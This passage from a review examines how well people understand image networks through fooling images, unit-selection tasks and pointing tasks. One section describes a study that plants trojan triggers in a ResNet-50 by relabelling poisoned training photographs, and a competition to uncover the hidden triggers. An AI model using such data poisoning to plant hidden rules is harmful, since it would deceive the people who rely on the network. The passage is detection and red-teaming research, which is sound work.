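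People and the ResNet disagreed much more about the segments chosen by people. Earlier studies that Müller and colleagues review had also produced conflicting results. In one, people needed fewer segments to recognise a scene when an attribution method had chosen them than when other people had. Those other people had chosen the main object and left out its surroundings, which help people recognise a scene. In another, networks classified birds from a smaller area when it came from people's eye movements than when it came from attribution maps. In a third, maps of people's eye movements identified the areas that mattered to a network better than four attribution methods did, although the people had not been trying to explain the network.

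## People guessing a network's label or a planted trigger from synthetic images

A fooling image is a synthetic pattern that a network confidently labels as an object, although people see no such object in it. Unlike a metamer, it has no original photograph, so experimenters ask people to guess the label the network gave it.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made a well-known set of fooling images in 2015 with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that makes random changes to images and keeps the changes that raise a network's score for a chosen category. It has the same goal as activation maximisation but does not use derivatives. One version changes individual pixels and produces images that look like television static. The other changes a formula that draws the whole image and produces regular, repeating shapes, such as a pattern of red cross-hatched lines that the network labels "baseball".

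### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can guess the labels a network gives to adversarial images. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 Mechanical Turk workers. In seven experiments, they told workers about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess its answers.

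The first experiment used 48 of the patterned images. Workers saw each one with two labels, the one AlexNet had given it and one taken at random from the other 47 images. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, where chance was 50%, and agreement was above chance for 45 of the 48 images.

A worker could do this by colour alone, because an orange-yellow blob is more likely to be a "bagel" than a "pinwheel". Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random label with the network's second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel". Agreement fell but stayed above chance for most images. They then showed all 48 labels at once. The network's label was among the workers' five most common answers for 63% of the images, against about 10% expected from guessing. They got nearly the same results when they asked another group "What is this?" without mentioning a machine.

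The other four experiments used different kinds of image:

- In the static experiment, workers saw eight static-like images together and picked the one that best matched a label, such as "robin", shown with five photographs of robins.
- In the digit experiment, the images were 100 handwritten digits that a network misread after a program had changed some of their pixels. Workers guessed the wrong digit that the network had read.
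- In the photograph experiment, a small patch of altered pixels in one corner had changed the network's label, for example from "daisy" to "jaguar".
- In the last experiment, the images were views of computer-drawn objects, such as an orange whose surface texture made a network label it a power drill.

Zhou and Firestone conclude that human intuition is "a reliable source of information about how machines will classify images".

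### Measuring the agreement again

The main criticism comes from *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020), which first objects to how Zhou and Firestone measured agreement. Apart from the 74% in the first experiment, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people, and the share of images, that scored above chance. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random matches the network on one image on average, so anyone who matched it on two counted as agreeing with it. Half of those who matched on exactly one image also counted. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of people guessing at random would have passed this test. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on half of the images.

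Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as average agreement, which the table compares with the original measures.

| Task | Chance | Average agreement | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned image, network's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% | 94% |
| Patterned image, network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% | 71% |
| Patterned image, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% | 79% |
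| Patterned image, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% | 81% |
| Label, eight static-like images | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% | 100% |
| Altered digit, nine other digits | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% | 73% |
| Photograph with an altered corner, two labels | 50% | 73.5% | 87% | 100% |
| Object with an altered texture, two labels | 50% | 59.6% | 83% | 78% |

A blog post, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, counts only people whose scores are too high to put down to luck. This lowers the share of people above chance from 91% to 31% when the choice is between the network's first and second labels, and from 81% to 8% for the static-like images. But this test is too strict. A person had to match at least five of the eight static-like images to pass, so the test would miss most people with a real but modest ability. Average agreement avoids both missing these people and counting lucky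 guessers.

People may have read the images equally well in both tasks, even though they scored 74% with two labels and 10% with 48. Suppose that how well each label fits an image varies randomly along a bell curve, and that people choose the label that fits best. If the network's label fits better than one random label 74% of the time, it will fit better than all 47 others only about 12% of the time. The two scores therefore suggest roughly the same ability, and the low one is not in itself evidence against Zhou and Firestone.

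The results for individual images are more damaging. In the 48-label data, Dujmović and colleagues found agreement at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images. Zhou and Firestone had counted only about ten, probably because they treated images barely above chance as above chance. When people were asked "What is this?", their most common answer differed from the network's label for more than three quarters of the images. Most people chose the network's label for only one image, "chainlink fence", which looks like a chainlink fence. Other images had some feature of the category, such as the repeating rectangles in "computer keyboard", which helped people rule out some labels but not settle on one.

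### Changing the wrong answers and the images

If people were ruling out labels by colour and rough shape, wrong labels that shared these features should lower their agreement with the network. Dujmović and colleagues took ten of the 48 images and gave each four labels. For one group of 100 people, the three wrong labels came at random from Zhou and Firestone's list. For another 100, the researchers picked wrong labels that seemed to share a visible feature with the image. For example, the network labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the other choices were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement was 49.8% with the random labels and 28.5% with the similar ones, where chance was 25%.

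The researchers knew the network's label when they picked the similar labels, and they could search all 1,000 ImageNet categories for tempting alternatives. A thorough enough search would probably find wrong labels that people prefer to the right one, so neither 28.5% nor 49.8% is a neutral measure of people's ability. But the network chose its label from the same 1,000 categories with over 99% confidence. The comparison is therefore good evidence that these images indicate a single category to the network but only a loose group of categories to people.

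How often people agreed with the network also depended on the image. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had made five images for each category. Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most like the category and which looked least like it, then asked other people to pick the network's label for each chosen image from among random wrong ones. People agreed with the network well above chance on the best images and significantly below chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both. Some difference was inevitable because people had chosen the two sets. However, if people and the network recognised a penguin by the same features, even the worst penguin image should have led people towards the network's label.

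Other types of fooling image barely helped people guess the network's label. When people chose from the same ten labels for every image, they agreed with the network about 26% of the time on images made to fool networks trained on ImageNet, but close to the 10% chance level on images made to fool networks trained on handwritten digits. For the static-like digit images, agreement did not differ from chance.

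Dujmović and colleagues also made new static-like images for ImageNet networks. They essentially used activation maximisation without a regulariser, and stopped when AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave the chosen category more than 99% confidence. Two hundred people saw three of these images at a time, with photographs of a category, and chose the image that matched the photographs. They scored at chance for both networks, and they chose no single image correctly significantly more often than chance. People had done better with Zhou and Firestone's static-like images, but many of those contained a small, faint object near the centre.

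Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that people would see the resemblance in images that fool many networks, provided the fooling pattern is visible and robust. Dujmović and colleagues tested this in their last experiment, using 20 images to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. People again scored above chance when the wrong labels were random, but slightly below chance when they were similar-looking ones. The first author had removed images that looked like their category, which biases the scores downwards but cannot explain the difference between the two sets of wrong labels, because both groups of participants saw the same images.

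### Inferring an error without sharing it

Even high agreement between people's guesses and the network's answers would not show that people see as the network does. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* points out that people who know a machine has made a mistake can look for its cause. A person who sees a clear "4" with stray pixels can reason that the machine may have read a "9" without being tempted to read a "9" themselves. In the digit experiment, people often did not reason even this way. The blog post reports that "8" was by far the most common guess, whatever the network had answered.

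Zhou and Firestone asked one group "What is this?", which did not require them to think about a machine, and their answers were much the same. The scores therefore probably did not depend on a special skill in reasoning about machines. But this group also had to choose from the list of 48 labels, and people can pick the closest match without recognising an object. Zhou and Firestone accept that their participants probably did not recognise most of the images spontaneously. They compare the task to seeing that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one. They add that a network cannot distinguish between looking like something and being it, since it must assign a label from its list however poor the match.

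The objection weakens the claim that people and networks process images alike, which was Zhou and Firestone's main interest. It matters less for interpretability, where the aim is to predict what a network will do. An auditor who can work out why a network confuses an orange with a power drill has learned something useful about it, even if they would never make the same mistake.

Zhou and Firestone were right that people can guess the network's label more often than chance for some kinds of fooling image, mainly those with visible shapes and colours, if the wrong labels are random. Dujmović and colleagues found this with new participants too. But people scored at chance on static-like images, so the broader claim that people can decipher fooling images in general does not hold. Neither set of results justifies treating a good score on a few images as a measure of how well people can predict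 the network.

### Triggers planted in a network

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew which label the network had given but not which property of the image had led to it. If people chose "baseball" because of the red lines, the researchers could not tell whether the network had used them too. One way to know is to deliberately make a network respond to a property the researchers have chosen.

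Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did this with trojans, which are hidden rules that make a network give a particular wrong label whenever a trigger is present. They took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet photographs and trained it further on the same photographs, after adding triggers to a small fraction and changing their labels. For instance, they relabelled some photographs that contained a fork as "cicada", and the network learned to associate forks with cicadas. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points.

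They planted 12 triggers of three kinds:

- Four were small patches pasted into a photograph: a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry.
- Four were styles that changed the look of the whole photograph: jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans and wood grain.
- Four were objects that occurred naturally in photographs: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut.

Half of the patches and styles worked in any photograph, and the other half worked only in photographs of one category of object. The green star, for example, made the network label a wallet an "orangutan" but was meant to have no effect on other objects.

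For each trigger, participants saw ten visualisations made by one method and chose which of eight options they resembled (chance 12.5%). The options were pictures for patches and styles, and words for natural objects. The researchers made the wrong options similar to the trigger in colour or meaning. Each of the nine methods had its own group of 100 people, and another 100 saw the visualisations from all nine together, for a total of 1,000 people.

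### Identification rates by method

Four of the nine methods were versions of activation maximisation. Two of them maximised the output for the category the trigger produces, such as "cicada", and the other two maximised ten neurons in the layer before the output that strongly affect it. Within each pair, one method built the image from waves, as Olah and colleagues do, and the other used a pattern network, a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position.

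The other five methods were designed to find something that could change the network's label for an existing photograph. TABOR comes from security research and tries to reconstruct the trigger. An adversarial patch is a small synthetic image that changes the label when pasted into a photograph. Two more methods made such patches with a generator trained to produce realistic images. One adjusted the generator's internal activations, and the other retrained the generator. SNAFUE searched about 265,000 natural image patches for those that affected the network most like the synthetic ones, so its participants saw parts of real pictures.

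The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each kind and over all 12.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation, category output, waves | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Activation maximisation, inner neurons, waves | 11% | 18% | 7% | 12% |
| Activation maximisation, category output, pattern network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
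| Activation maximisation, inner neurons, pattern network | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| TABOR | 20% | 27% | 9% | 18% |
| Adversarial patch | 48% | 18% | 25% | 30% |
| Generator, adjusted activations | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
| Generator, retrained | 42% | 13% | 71% | 42% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| All nine together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

The two methods that built images from waves scored no better than chance, while the same kind of search with a pattern network scored 37%. As with the HOG pictures, the way a method drew an image made a large difference to the score, even though the network was the same. Some of the low scores for inner neurons arose because the search failed and left only a grey image.

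Scores also varied widely between triggers. With the retrained generator, everyone identified the sandwich but only 1% identified the fork. That is far below chance, so the pictures led people to a wrong option. Each method's average therefore depends heavily on which triggers are chosen. If we treat the 12 triggers as a sample of possible ones, the 47% average for the best single method has a standard error of about ten percentage points. The order of the leading methods is uncertain, and Casper and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for showing images from all nine methods together.

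Casper and colleagues warn that a score above chance can also be misleading. Forty-five per cent of participants correctly chose the jellybean style from TABOR's images, which look essentially like noise. They suspect that the noise just looked more like jellybeans than like the other options. A control group shown visualisations of an unrelated category would have revealed how often people choose each option for such reasons. These biases probably largely cancel out over 12 questions, since the two least successful methods averaged almost exactly chance.

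### How planted triggers differ from learned features

Because the triggers were planted, a low score cannot mean that there was nothing to find. Casper and colleagues had checked how often each trigger worked in photographs outside the training set. The patches worked 92% to 98% of the time, the styles 82% to 100%, and the natural objects 31% to 43%. The network therefore does respond to the styles, and people may have failed to identify them because the synthetic images do not show them or because people cannot recognise them there. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. People did best with natural objects, the least reliable triggers, so their scores do not simply follow how reliably a trigger works.

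It is less clear whether the results apply to features that a network learns by itself. Casper and colleagues regard the natural objects as the most realistic triggers. Learning to associate forks with cicadas is much like learning from ordinary photographs to associate forks with food. But they also note that planting a trojan tends to create an unusually strong association, so a trojan may be much easier to find than a real fault.

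The choice of triggers probably makes the task easier too. Casper and colleagues deliberately used things that most people would recognise, but a network may rely on a texture or a combination of shapes that has no name. Participants also had a list that always included the right answer. Someone searching for an unknown fault has no such list, and would have to decide whether a fork-like shape is a fork, a rake or nothing important.

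### The follow-up competition

The organisers then held a competition with two challenges, which ended in March 2024. The first was to beat the 49% identification rate with a new method on the same 12 triggers. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yun and colleagues' entry, an improved version of the retrained generator, set a new record. The organisers' website, MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, ranks it ahead of three others: a method that refines a synthetic trigger with a diffusion model, one that gives people words instead of pictures, and Tagade and Rumbelow's prototype generation.

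Prototype generation came last of the four, although Tagade and Rumbelow had designed it to produce images that activate networks much as photographs do. They deliberately used few of the constraints that make images look natural, and accept that stronger ones might help people recognise the features. They also found that a category's ordinary features tended to crowd out the trigger. An image of everything the network associates with "cicada" may accurately show mostly cicadas, which does not help anyone find the fork. The ranking thus reflects both how readable each method's images are and how well the method isolates a hidden rule.

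The second challenge was to find four more triggers that the organisers had kept secret, all of them natural objects. Entrants had no options to choose from and one guess per trigger. The answers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Five entrants made 15 correct guesses out of 20. Two of them found all four triggers, and all five found the spoon.

Entrants had no list of options, so they could not succeed by eliminating wrong answers, which makes this in one way stronger evidence than the survey. However, they were researchers using their own tools, not members of the public looking at pictures, and the rules allowed any means of finding the triggers. Both entrants who found all four triggers used methods that compare the altered network with a normal one, which helps to separate the trigger from everything else the network associates with the category. Nobody has such a normal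 copy for a fault that a network picked up during its original training.

No method in the original study or the competition reliably helped people identify the styles. In the competition report, Casper and colleagues suggest that current techniques may be unable to reveal styles, or that styles may be too hard for crowdworkers to interpret.

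## People choosing which image activates a unit

Participants can pick a planted trigger, such as "fork", from a list of names. Many units that a network learns by itself have no obvious name, so researchers instead show people reference images for a unit and ask which of two photographs activates it more.

Borowski and colleagues were the first to test people in this way on units in the middle of a network rather than on its final labels. To find out how much synthetic images help, they compared them with natural photographs that strongly activate the unit. The photographs are a much simpler form of explanation and served as a baseline that a more elaborate method should beat.

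### Synthetic and natural references

In Experiment I, ten people familiar with convolutional networks answered questions about 45 channels of Inception-V1. Borowski and colleagues had drawn 36 of the channels at random and hand-picked the other nine because they seemed easy to interpret. In each trial, the two query photographs appeared in the middle of the screen. Nine reference images that activate the channel strongly appeared on one side, and nine that activate it as little as possible appeared on the other. Participants had unlimited time, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and learned the right answer after each trial. Everyone did the task with synthetic references, natural references and no references.

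Experiment II had 23 participants, 10 of them experts, and 80 channels, most of them new. It also varied the number of references. The table gives the share of correct answers, with a margin of two standard errors. Random guessing would get 50% right.

| Experiment and references | Synthetic | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| I: nine strongest and nine weakest | 82% ± 4 | 92% ± 2 |
| II: nine strongest and nine weakest | 72% ± 4 | 91% ± 3 |
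| II: one strongest only | 65% ± 5 | 73% ± 4 |

Participants in Experiment I scored close to chance without reference images, so the synthetic images clearly helped, but natural images helped more in every comparison. When participants answered correctly, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with natural images than with synthetic ones, and they were highly confident much more often.

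The score with 18 natural references was almost the same in both experiments, but the score with synthetic ones was ten points lower in the second. Including lay participants probably doesn't explain the drop, because experts and lay people did about equally well (p = 0.44). With only 10 experts and 13 lay people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but its results don't suggest that reading these images takes special training. The change of channels may explain more of the drop. Whatever the cause, the 82% score is not a fixed measure of how informative synthetic images are.

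### Which channels people found easy

Early layers tend to detect stripes, colours and textures, and late layers detect objects or their parts. Participants did well with both. In Experiment I, only the earliest and latest of the nine layers seemed slightly harder. The early layers were not easier with synthetic images, although Borowski and colleagues had expected them to be. With only five channels per layer, the experiment could not detect small differences between layers.

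Hand-picking the channels also made little difference. Accuracy was slightly higher than for random channels, but not significantly so for either type of reference taken separately. In this task at least, published examples were not much clearer than a random selection, although critics of feature visualisation had suspected that they were unusually clear.

Individual channels varied more. Participants easily recognised clear shapes or parts of objects, such as dogs as opposed to humans. They struggled more when the references were very varied or the important detail was small, such as an eye. For one channel, four of the ten participants were right with synthetic references and nine with natural ones, while for another the numbers were reversed. These were the hardest cases among 45 channels with ten answers each, so luck probably exaggerates the contrast, but photographs evidently don't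 explain every channel better than synthetic images do.

Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly, and that they could not see what connected the references with the right photograph. People may therefore score highly on this task without a clear idea of what a channel detects.

### Why photographs help more

Natural references can help people choose correctly without explaining much about the channel. They come from the same collection as the query photographs and, like the correct query, are among those that activate the channel most. Suppose a channel responds to fur, and the photographs that activate it most all show dogs. Someone who sees nine dogs will correctly choose the query with a dog in it, without knowing whether the fur, the ears or the nose matters.

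Borowski and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that explanations are mainly needed for how units behave on natural images, and that supporters of synthetic images claim these images show more precisely what a unit detects. If so, synthetic images should have helped people at least as much as natural ones. The argument is convincing for predicting responses to ordinary photographs, but it does not show that people who saw photographs understood what caused the responses. This is why Zimmermann and colleagues went on to ask what happens when part of an image is covered.

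The synthetic images activated the channels about ten times as strongly as the natural references did, so they may show something that hardly matters for photographs. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation as soon as the activation reached a natural level, but the resulting pictures had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

Some participants found the synthetic images hard to read, and a few called them exhausting. Before the main task, participants rated how intuitively the synthetic images explained a set of photographs, on a scale from −100 to 100. The ratings varied greatly between participants and averaged near zero, even though all three channels in this part came from a set that looked easy to interpret.

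In *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*, Klein, Wichmann and Brendel (2023) asked participants to match five sets of natural images to visualisations instead of choosing between two photographs. A set shows what its images have in common, so an incidental object in one photograph is less likely to mislead participants. They wanted to find the most that people can learn from synthetic images, and concluded that it is not enough to explain hidden units.

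### Nine networks of different sizes

Researchers developed the usual visualisation method on Inception-V1, a 2014 network also called GoogLeNet. Later networks are larger and more accurate, and in some respects their mistakes are more like people's, so their units might be easier to understand. A larger network might also have enough units to give each feature its own, instead of making one unit respond to several unrelated things.

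*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this with nine networks, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. The others were DenseNet-201, WideResNet-50, three versions of ResNet-50 and two versions of ViT-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others. One ResNet-50 was trained adversarially. Another ResNet-50 and one ViT-B were trained with CLIP, a method in which a network learns to match images with their captions, on 400 million captioned images. The standard versions were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs.

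This time, Mechanical Turk workers did the same task, with 18 references and two extreme queries. For each network, 63 workers judged 84 randomly chosen units, so that 30 people saw each unit. In total, more than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units. The scores use only the answers that passed the quality checks, about 76,000, which excluded people who rushed, took too long or failed questions with an obvious answer.

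With natural references, people scored about 80% for every network. The networks' own accuracy on ImageNet varied much more, from roughly 60% to 85%, and had no visible relationship with the human scores. People did not score higher for any of the newer networks than for GoogLeNet, and they did somewhat worse for ConvNeXt and ViT. They also did no better for networks whose mistakes resemble people's.

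Zimmermann and colleagues tested seven networks with both synthetic and natural references, and the synthetic ones helped less for all seven. They left out the two vision transformers because they knew of no sound way to make synthetic images for them. Scores with synthetic references also tended to be lower for the more accurate networks. This might mean that newer networks have less interpretable units, or only that a method developed on GoogLeNet makes worse images for other networks. To prevent the second problem, they adjusted the length of the search and the variety of the images separately for each unit, but they could not revisit every choice in the method.

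People scored substantially higher with synthetic images from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 than with those from the standard one, just as they recognise the adversarially trained network's metamers more easily. For both networks, they still scored far higher with natural reference images.

### How much the comparison can show about scale

Zimmermann and colleagues designed the experiment to detect differences of about ten percentage points, which they considered large enough to matter in practice. In their pilot study, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 84 units per network, the difference between two networks' mean scores has a standard error of a little over two points. The experiment is good evidence that none of these networks is far easier to interpret than the others, but a difference of three or four points could be due to chance in which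 units they sampled.

The networks also differ in more than size. The CLIP versions were trained on more images but also on a different task, and ConvNeXt has more weights than GoogLeNet but also a different design. These other differences could in principle hide a benefit from scale. The title's claim still holds, because it is only that scale alone is not enough, and the human scores give no reason to expect the next, larger network to be easier to understand.

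Averages may also hide differences between networks in where the interpretable units are. For most of the networks, a layer's position did not predict well how people performed. For the two CLIP networks, people did better with later layers, with rank correlations of 0.39 for the ResNet and 0.64 for the ViT. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make late layers easier to interpret and early ones harder.

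### Less extreme photographs

All these scores come from queries chosen to make the task easy. Out of 50,000 photographs, Borowski and colleagues took one query from the 20 that activated a channel least and the other from the 110 that activated it most. If the channel detects stripes, one photograph is probably full of them and the other has none. A rough idea of what the channel detects is enough to tell them apart. Most photographs lie between these extremes, and a person who understood the channel should be able to compare those too.

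Zimmermann and colleagues tested less extreme queries on two networks, the standard ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. They kept the same references but drew the more strongly activating query photograph from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations, and made the weaker one correspondingly less extreme. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile. With synthetic references, which they tested this way only for the standard ResNet-50, accuracy fell almost to chance.

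If a unit's activations follow a bell curve, moving the queries to the 99th percentile removes about a third of the difference that people have to detect. The original queries came from just beyond the 180 most extreme photographs at each end of a set of over a million, which puts the high and low queries about 7.2 standard deviations apart. The gap is 4.7 at the 99th percentile, 3.3 at the 95th and 2.1 at the 85th.

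Some decline in accuracy was inevitable, but people who had studied a unit's most extreme images often could not pick out a photograph at the 95th percentile, even though it activates the unit more than 19 out of 20 others do. The units that people found easiest in the original task were not reliably the easiest with harder queries, so a high score on extreme photographs does not identify the units that people understand more generally.

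Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task is unfair, since a unit might respond to one thing at the top of its range and to something else lower down, which would make the references misleading. They found that the activations of 15 GoogLeNet units each had a single smooth peak, with no separate cluster at the top, and concluded that the harder queries probably reflect the same behaviour. But a unit that responds strongly to dog faces and weakly to many kinds of brown fabric could also have a single smooth peak. If many units are like this, the low scores are not the participants' fault, and the references do not explain most of what the units do.

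### Choosing by elimination

Participants in the first experiments had mentioned that they could also succeed by elimination. If one of the two queries clearly resembled the images that activate a channel least, they could reject it and choose the other without knowing what the channel detects.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well this strategy works. They repeated the task for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, keeping the weakly activating references but replacing the strongly activating ones with photographs from the exact middle of each unit's range. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 participants). Both are significantly above 50%.

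Borowski and colleagues' condition without references could not have revealed this, because it also removed the weakly activating images. Their result shows that the two query images alone are not enough to identify the answer, but it does not show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from elimination.

Colin and colleagues argue that networks need different baselines. In the 2023 study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. These scores are 23 and 27 points above the new baselines, respectively, which reverses the networks' order. Both differences between the networks are small enough to come from the choice of units, so neither order is reliable. It is safer to conclude that a raw score of 80% may include several points gained by elimination, and that the number of such points can vary between networks.

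Choosing by elimination is only partly a fault in the test, because knowing what fails to activate a unit is also knowledge about the unit, and people can get it only from the references. But most researchers mean much more than this by understanding a feature, since someone who knows only that a unit does not detect corn cannot say what it does detect.

### A program in place of the participants

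Testing people is slow and expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. They published their data partly so that others could develop a program to predict the human scores, and they hope developers will eventually train networks to score well on such a program.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people score higher on units that respond to one small spot in an image, or on units that respond to few images. They found no consistent relationship between either property and the human scores.

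A more successful approach has a program do the same task as people. Someone choosing between two photographs mostly judges which looks more like the references, and a program that estimates how similar two images look to people can make that comparison too. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced human judgements with a computed similarity between pairs of images, and the resulting scores correlate with the human ones, according to Colin and colleagues. The differences that Zimmermann and colleagues found between networks came mainly from a minority of units that are very hard to interpret. They linked these units to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units and so has to mix several features in one unit.

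This may help explain why the human study found such similar averages. If networks differ mainly in how many very hard units they have, a random sample of 84 units will include only a few of them, and the typical unit will be about equally hard in every network.

A program that copies the two-photograph task has the same weaknesses. It can succeed by elimination, and a high score with extreme queries does not guarantee a high score with ordinary ones. If networks were trained on the measure, they could also learn units whose top photographs look very similar but whose responses to other photographs are no easier to predict.

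*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes several measures computed from the images that activate a unit, including "clarity", for how easy it is to see a common theme, and "polysemanticity", for whether there are several distinct themes. The paper compares these measures with people's judgements in user studies and reports that the measures often do better than the participants. This is useful for sorting images consistently, but less clearly an advantage for finding out what people can understand, since a theme that only a program can detect does not help them.

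### Pointing to a feature

In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), participants study the references for a feature and then click where they think it is in a single new photograph. Because they don't choose between two photographs, they can't answer by eliminating the wrong one.

Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers. Two were trained on category labels. The other four were foundation models, which are trained on broad data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions. Colin and colleagues chose the three features that mattered most to the label of each of 559 photographs from different ImageNet categories. As references, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs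 that strongly activate the feature, and heatmaps of where it was active in them.

The score depends on an attribution map of the new photograph. Let p be the share of the map's pixels with values no higher than the one the participant clicked, and let m be the same share for a pixel of average value. The score is then

s = p / 2m if p is below m, and s = ½ + (p − m) / 2(1 − m) otherwise

If the average value lies at the 70th percentile of the map, a click at the 85th percentile is halfway from the average to the top and scores 0.75. A click on a pixel of average value always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But random clicks would average 0.40 in this example, and their average score tends to be lower when a feature is more concentrated in one place.

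The next table gives the median scores of 228 participants as percentages, from the longer account in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. The first column of scores uses the attribution method RISE, and the second rescores the same clicks with another, HSIC. The last column shows how often each network's choice of the odd one out among three objects matched people's, where chance is 33%.

| Network | Learned from | Score with RISE | Score with HSIC | Agreement on the odd one out |
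|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 50.6 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 47.5 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 72.2 | 50.7 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 72.4 | 43.3 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 57.8 | 40.8 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 64.9 | 41.9 |

All four foundation models scored lower than ViT-B, the label-trained network of the same size, and Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable. The evidence is strong for SigLIP and DINOv2, which score well below ViT-B with both attribution methods. CLIP and DINOv3 are about six points below ViT-B with RISE but less than two points below it with HSIC, and both then score higher than the smaller label-trained network. The conclusion for these two models therefore depends heavily on which method's map is used as the right answer.

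The selection of features may also favour the networks trained on labels, because it picks features that matter for naming ImageNet categories. These features probably often lie on the main object in a photograph. The instructions warned participants that the feature might lie elsewhere, but someone who ignored the references and clicked on the main object might still do well. Running the task without references would show how well this strategy works.

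### Asking people to describe a feature

In a second task, Colin and colleagues asked other participants to describe each feature in a short sentence. They used one program to measure how well each description matched the images that activate the feature, and another to measure how similar different people's descriptions were. ViT-B again scored higher than all four foundation models on both measures. Because this task does not depend on where anyone clicks, the result is further evidence that the difference is real.

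It also shows that a feeling of understanding can be misleading. Participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but those were the descriptions they agreed on least. DINOv2 also had the lowest score in the pointing task.

Zhou and colleagues used a similar task to compare visualisation methods rather than networks. Without knowing which method had made the images, raters looked at four synthetic images for each of 100 sparse-autoencoder features, described what the images had in common, and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. Zhou and colleagues' own diffusion-based method received higher ratings than two earlier ones, but only four of the six raters were human, and the other two were AI models. Clear images may also misrepresent what a feature responds to, and the task didn't test for this because raters never had to use the images to predict the feature's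 response to a new photograph.

### Which kind of similarity to people matters

A network represents two images as similar if they produce similar activations, and researchers can compare these similarities with people's judgements. Colin and colleagues distinguish fine-grained judgements about small visual differences, such as those between two species of butterfly, from coarse-grained judgements about broad categories, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or more like grass.

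Across the six networks, the pointing scores correlated with how closely a network agreed with people's coarse-grained judgements (0.84, p = 0.04), but not significantly with how closely it agreed with their fine-grained judgements (−0.41). Colin and colleagues suggest that people find a network's features easier to understand when it groups the world into roughly the same broad categories as they do. A network's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict the scores, which is consistent with the earlier comparison of nine networks.

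Six networks are very few for such a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.1 to 0.98. If we rank the networks in the table instead of using their exact scores, the correlation falls to about 0.77 and is no longer significant. A second set of coarse-grained judgements gave 0.71, also not significant. Colin and colleagues also tested several other properties, which makes it more likely that one of them would correlate by chance.

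One of these other properties predicted the pointing scores even better. In the longer paper, Colin and colleagues measured how concentrated each feature's activity is in a small part of the image, and this correlated at 0.91 with the scores. They measured it on the same kind of map they used to score the clicks, which may account for part of the relationship, but it also predicted how well people's descriptions fitted the features. A similar property had almost no predictive power for individual units in the two-photograph task. The results may differ because the first concerns averages for whole networks and the second concerns single units, or because a feature in one small place is easier to point to but not easier to recognise in a choice between two photographs.

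*Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests whether similarity to people matters by comparing DINOv2 with a version trained further to match human similarity judgements. It reports a trend towards more interpretable features in the altered version. Because the two networks belong to the same family, this comparison leaves fewer alternative explanations than a correlation across six networks that differ in many ways.

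## People predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Olah and colleagues' main argument for synthetic images is that they isolate what causes a unit to respond. A photograph of a dog's eyes usually shows the rest of its face too, so it can leave unclear which of these the unit responds to. A synthetic image should show just eyes if the unit responds to eyes, and a whole face if it responds to faces.

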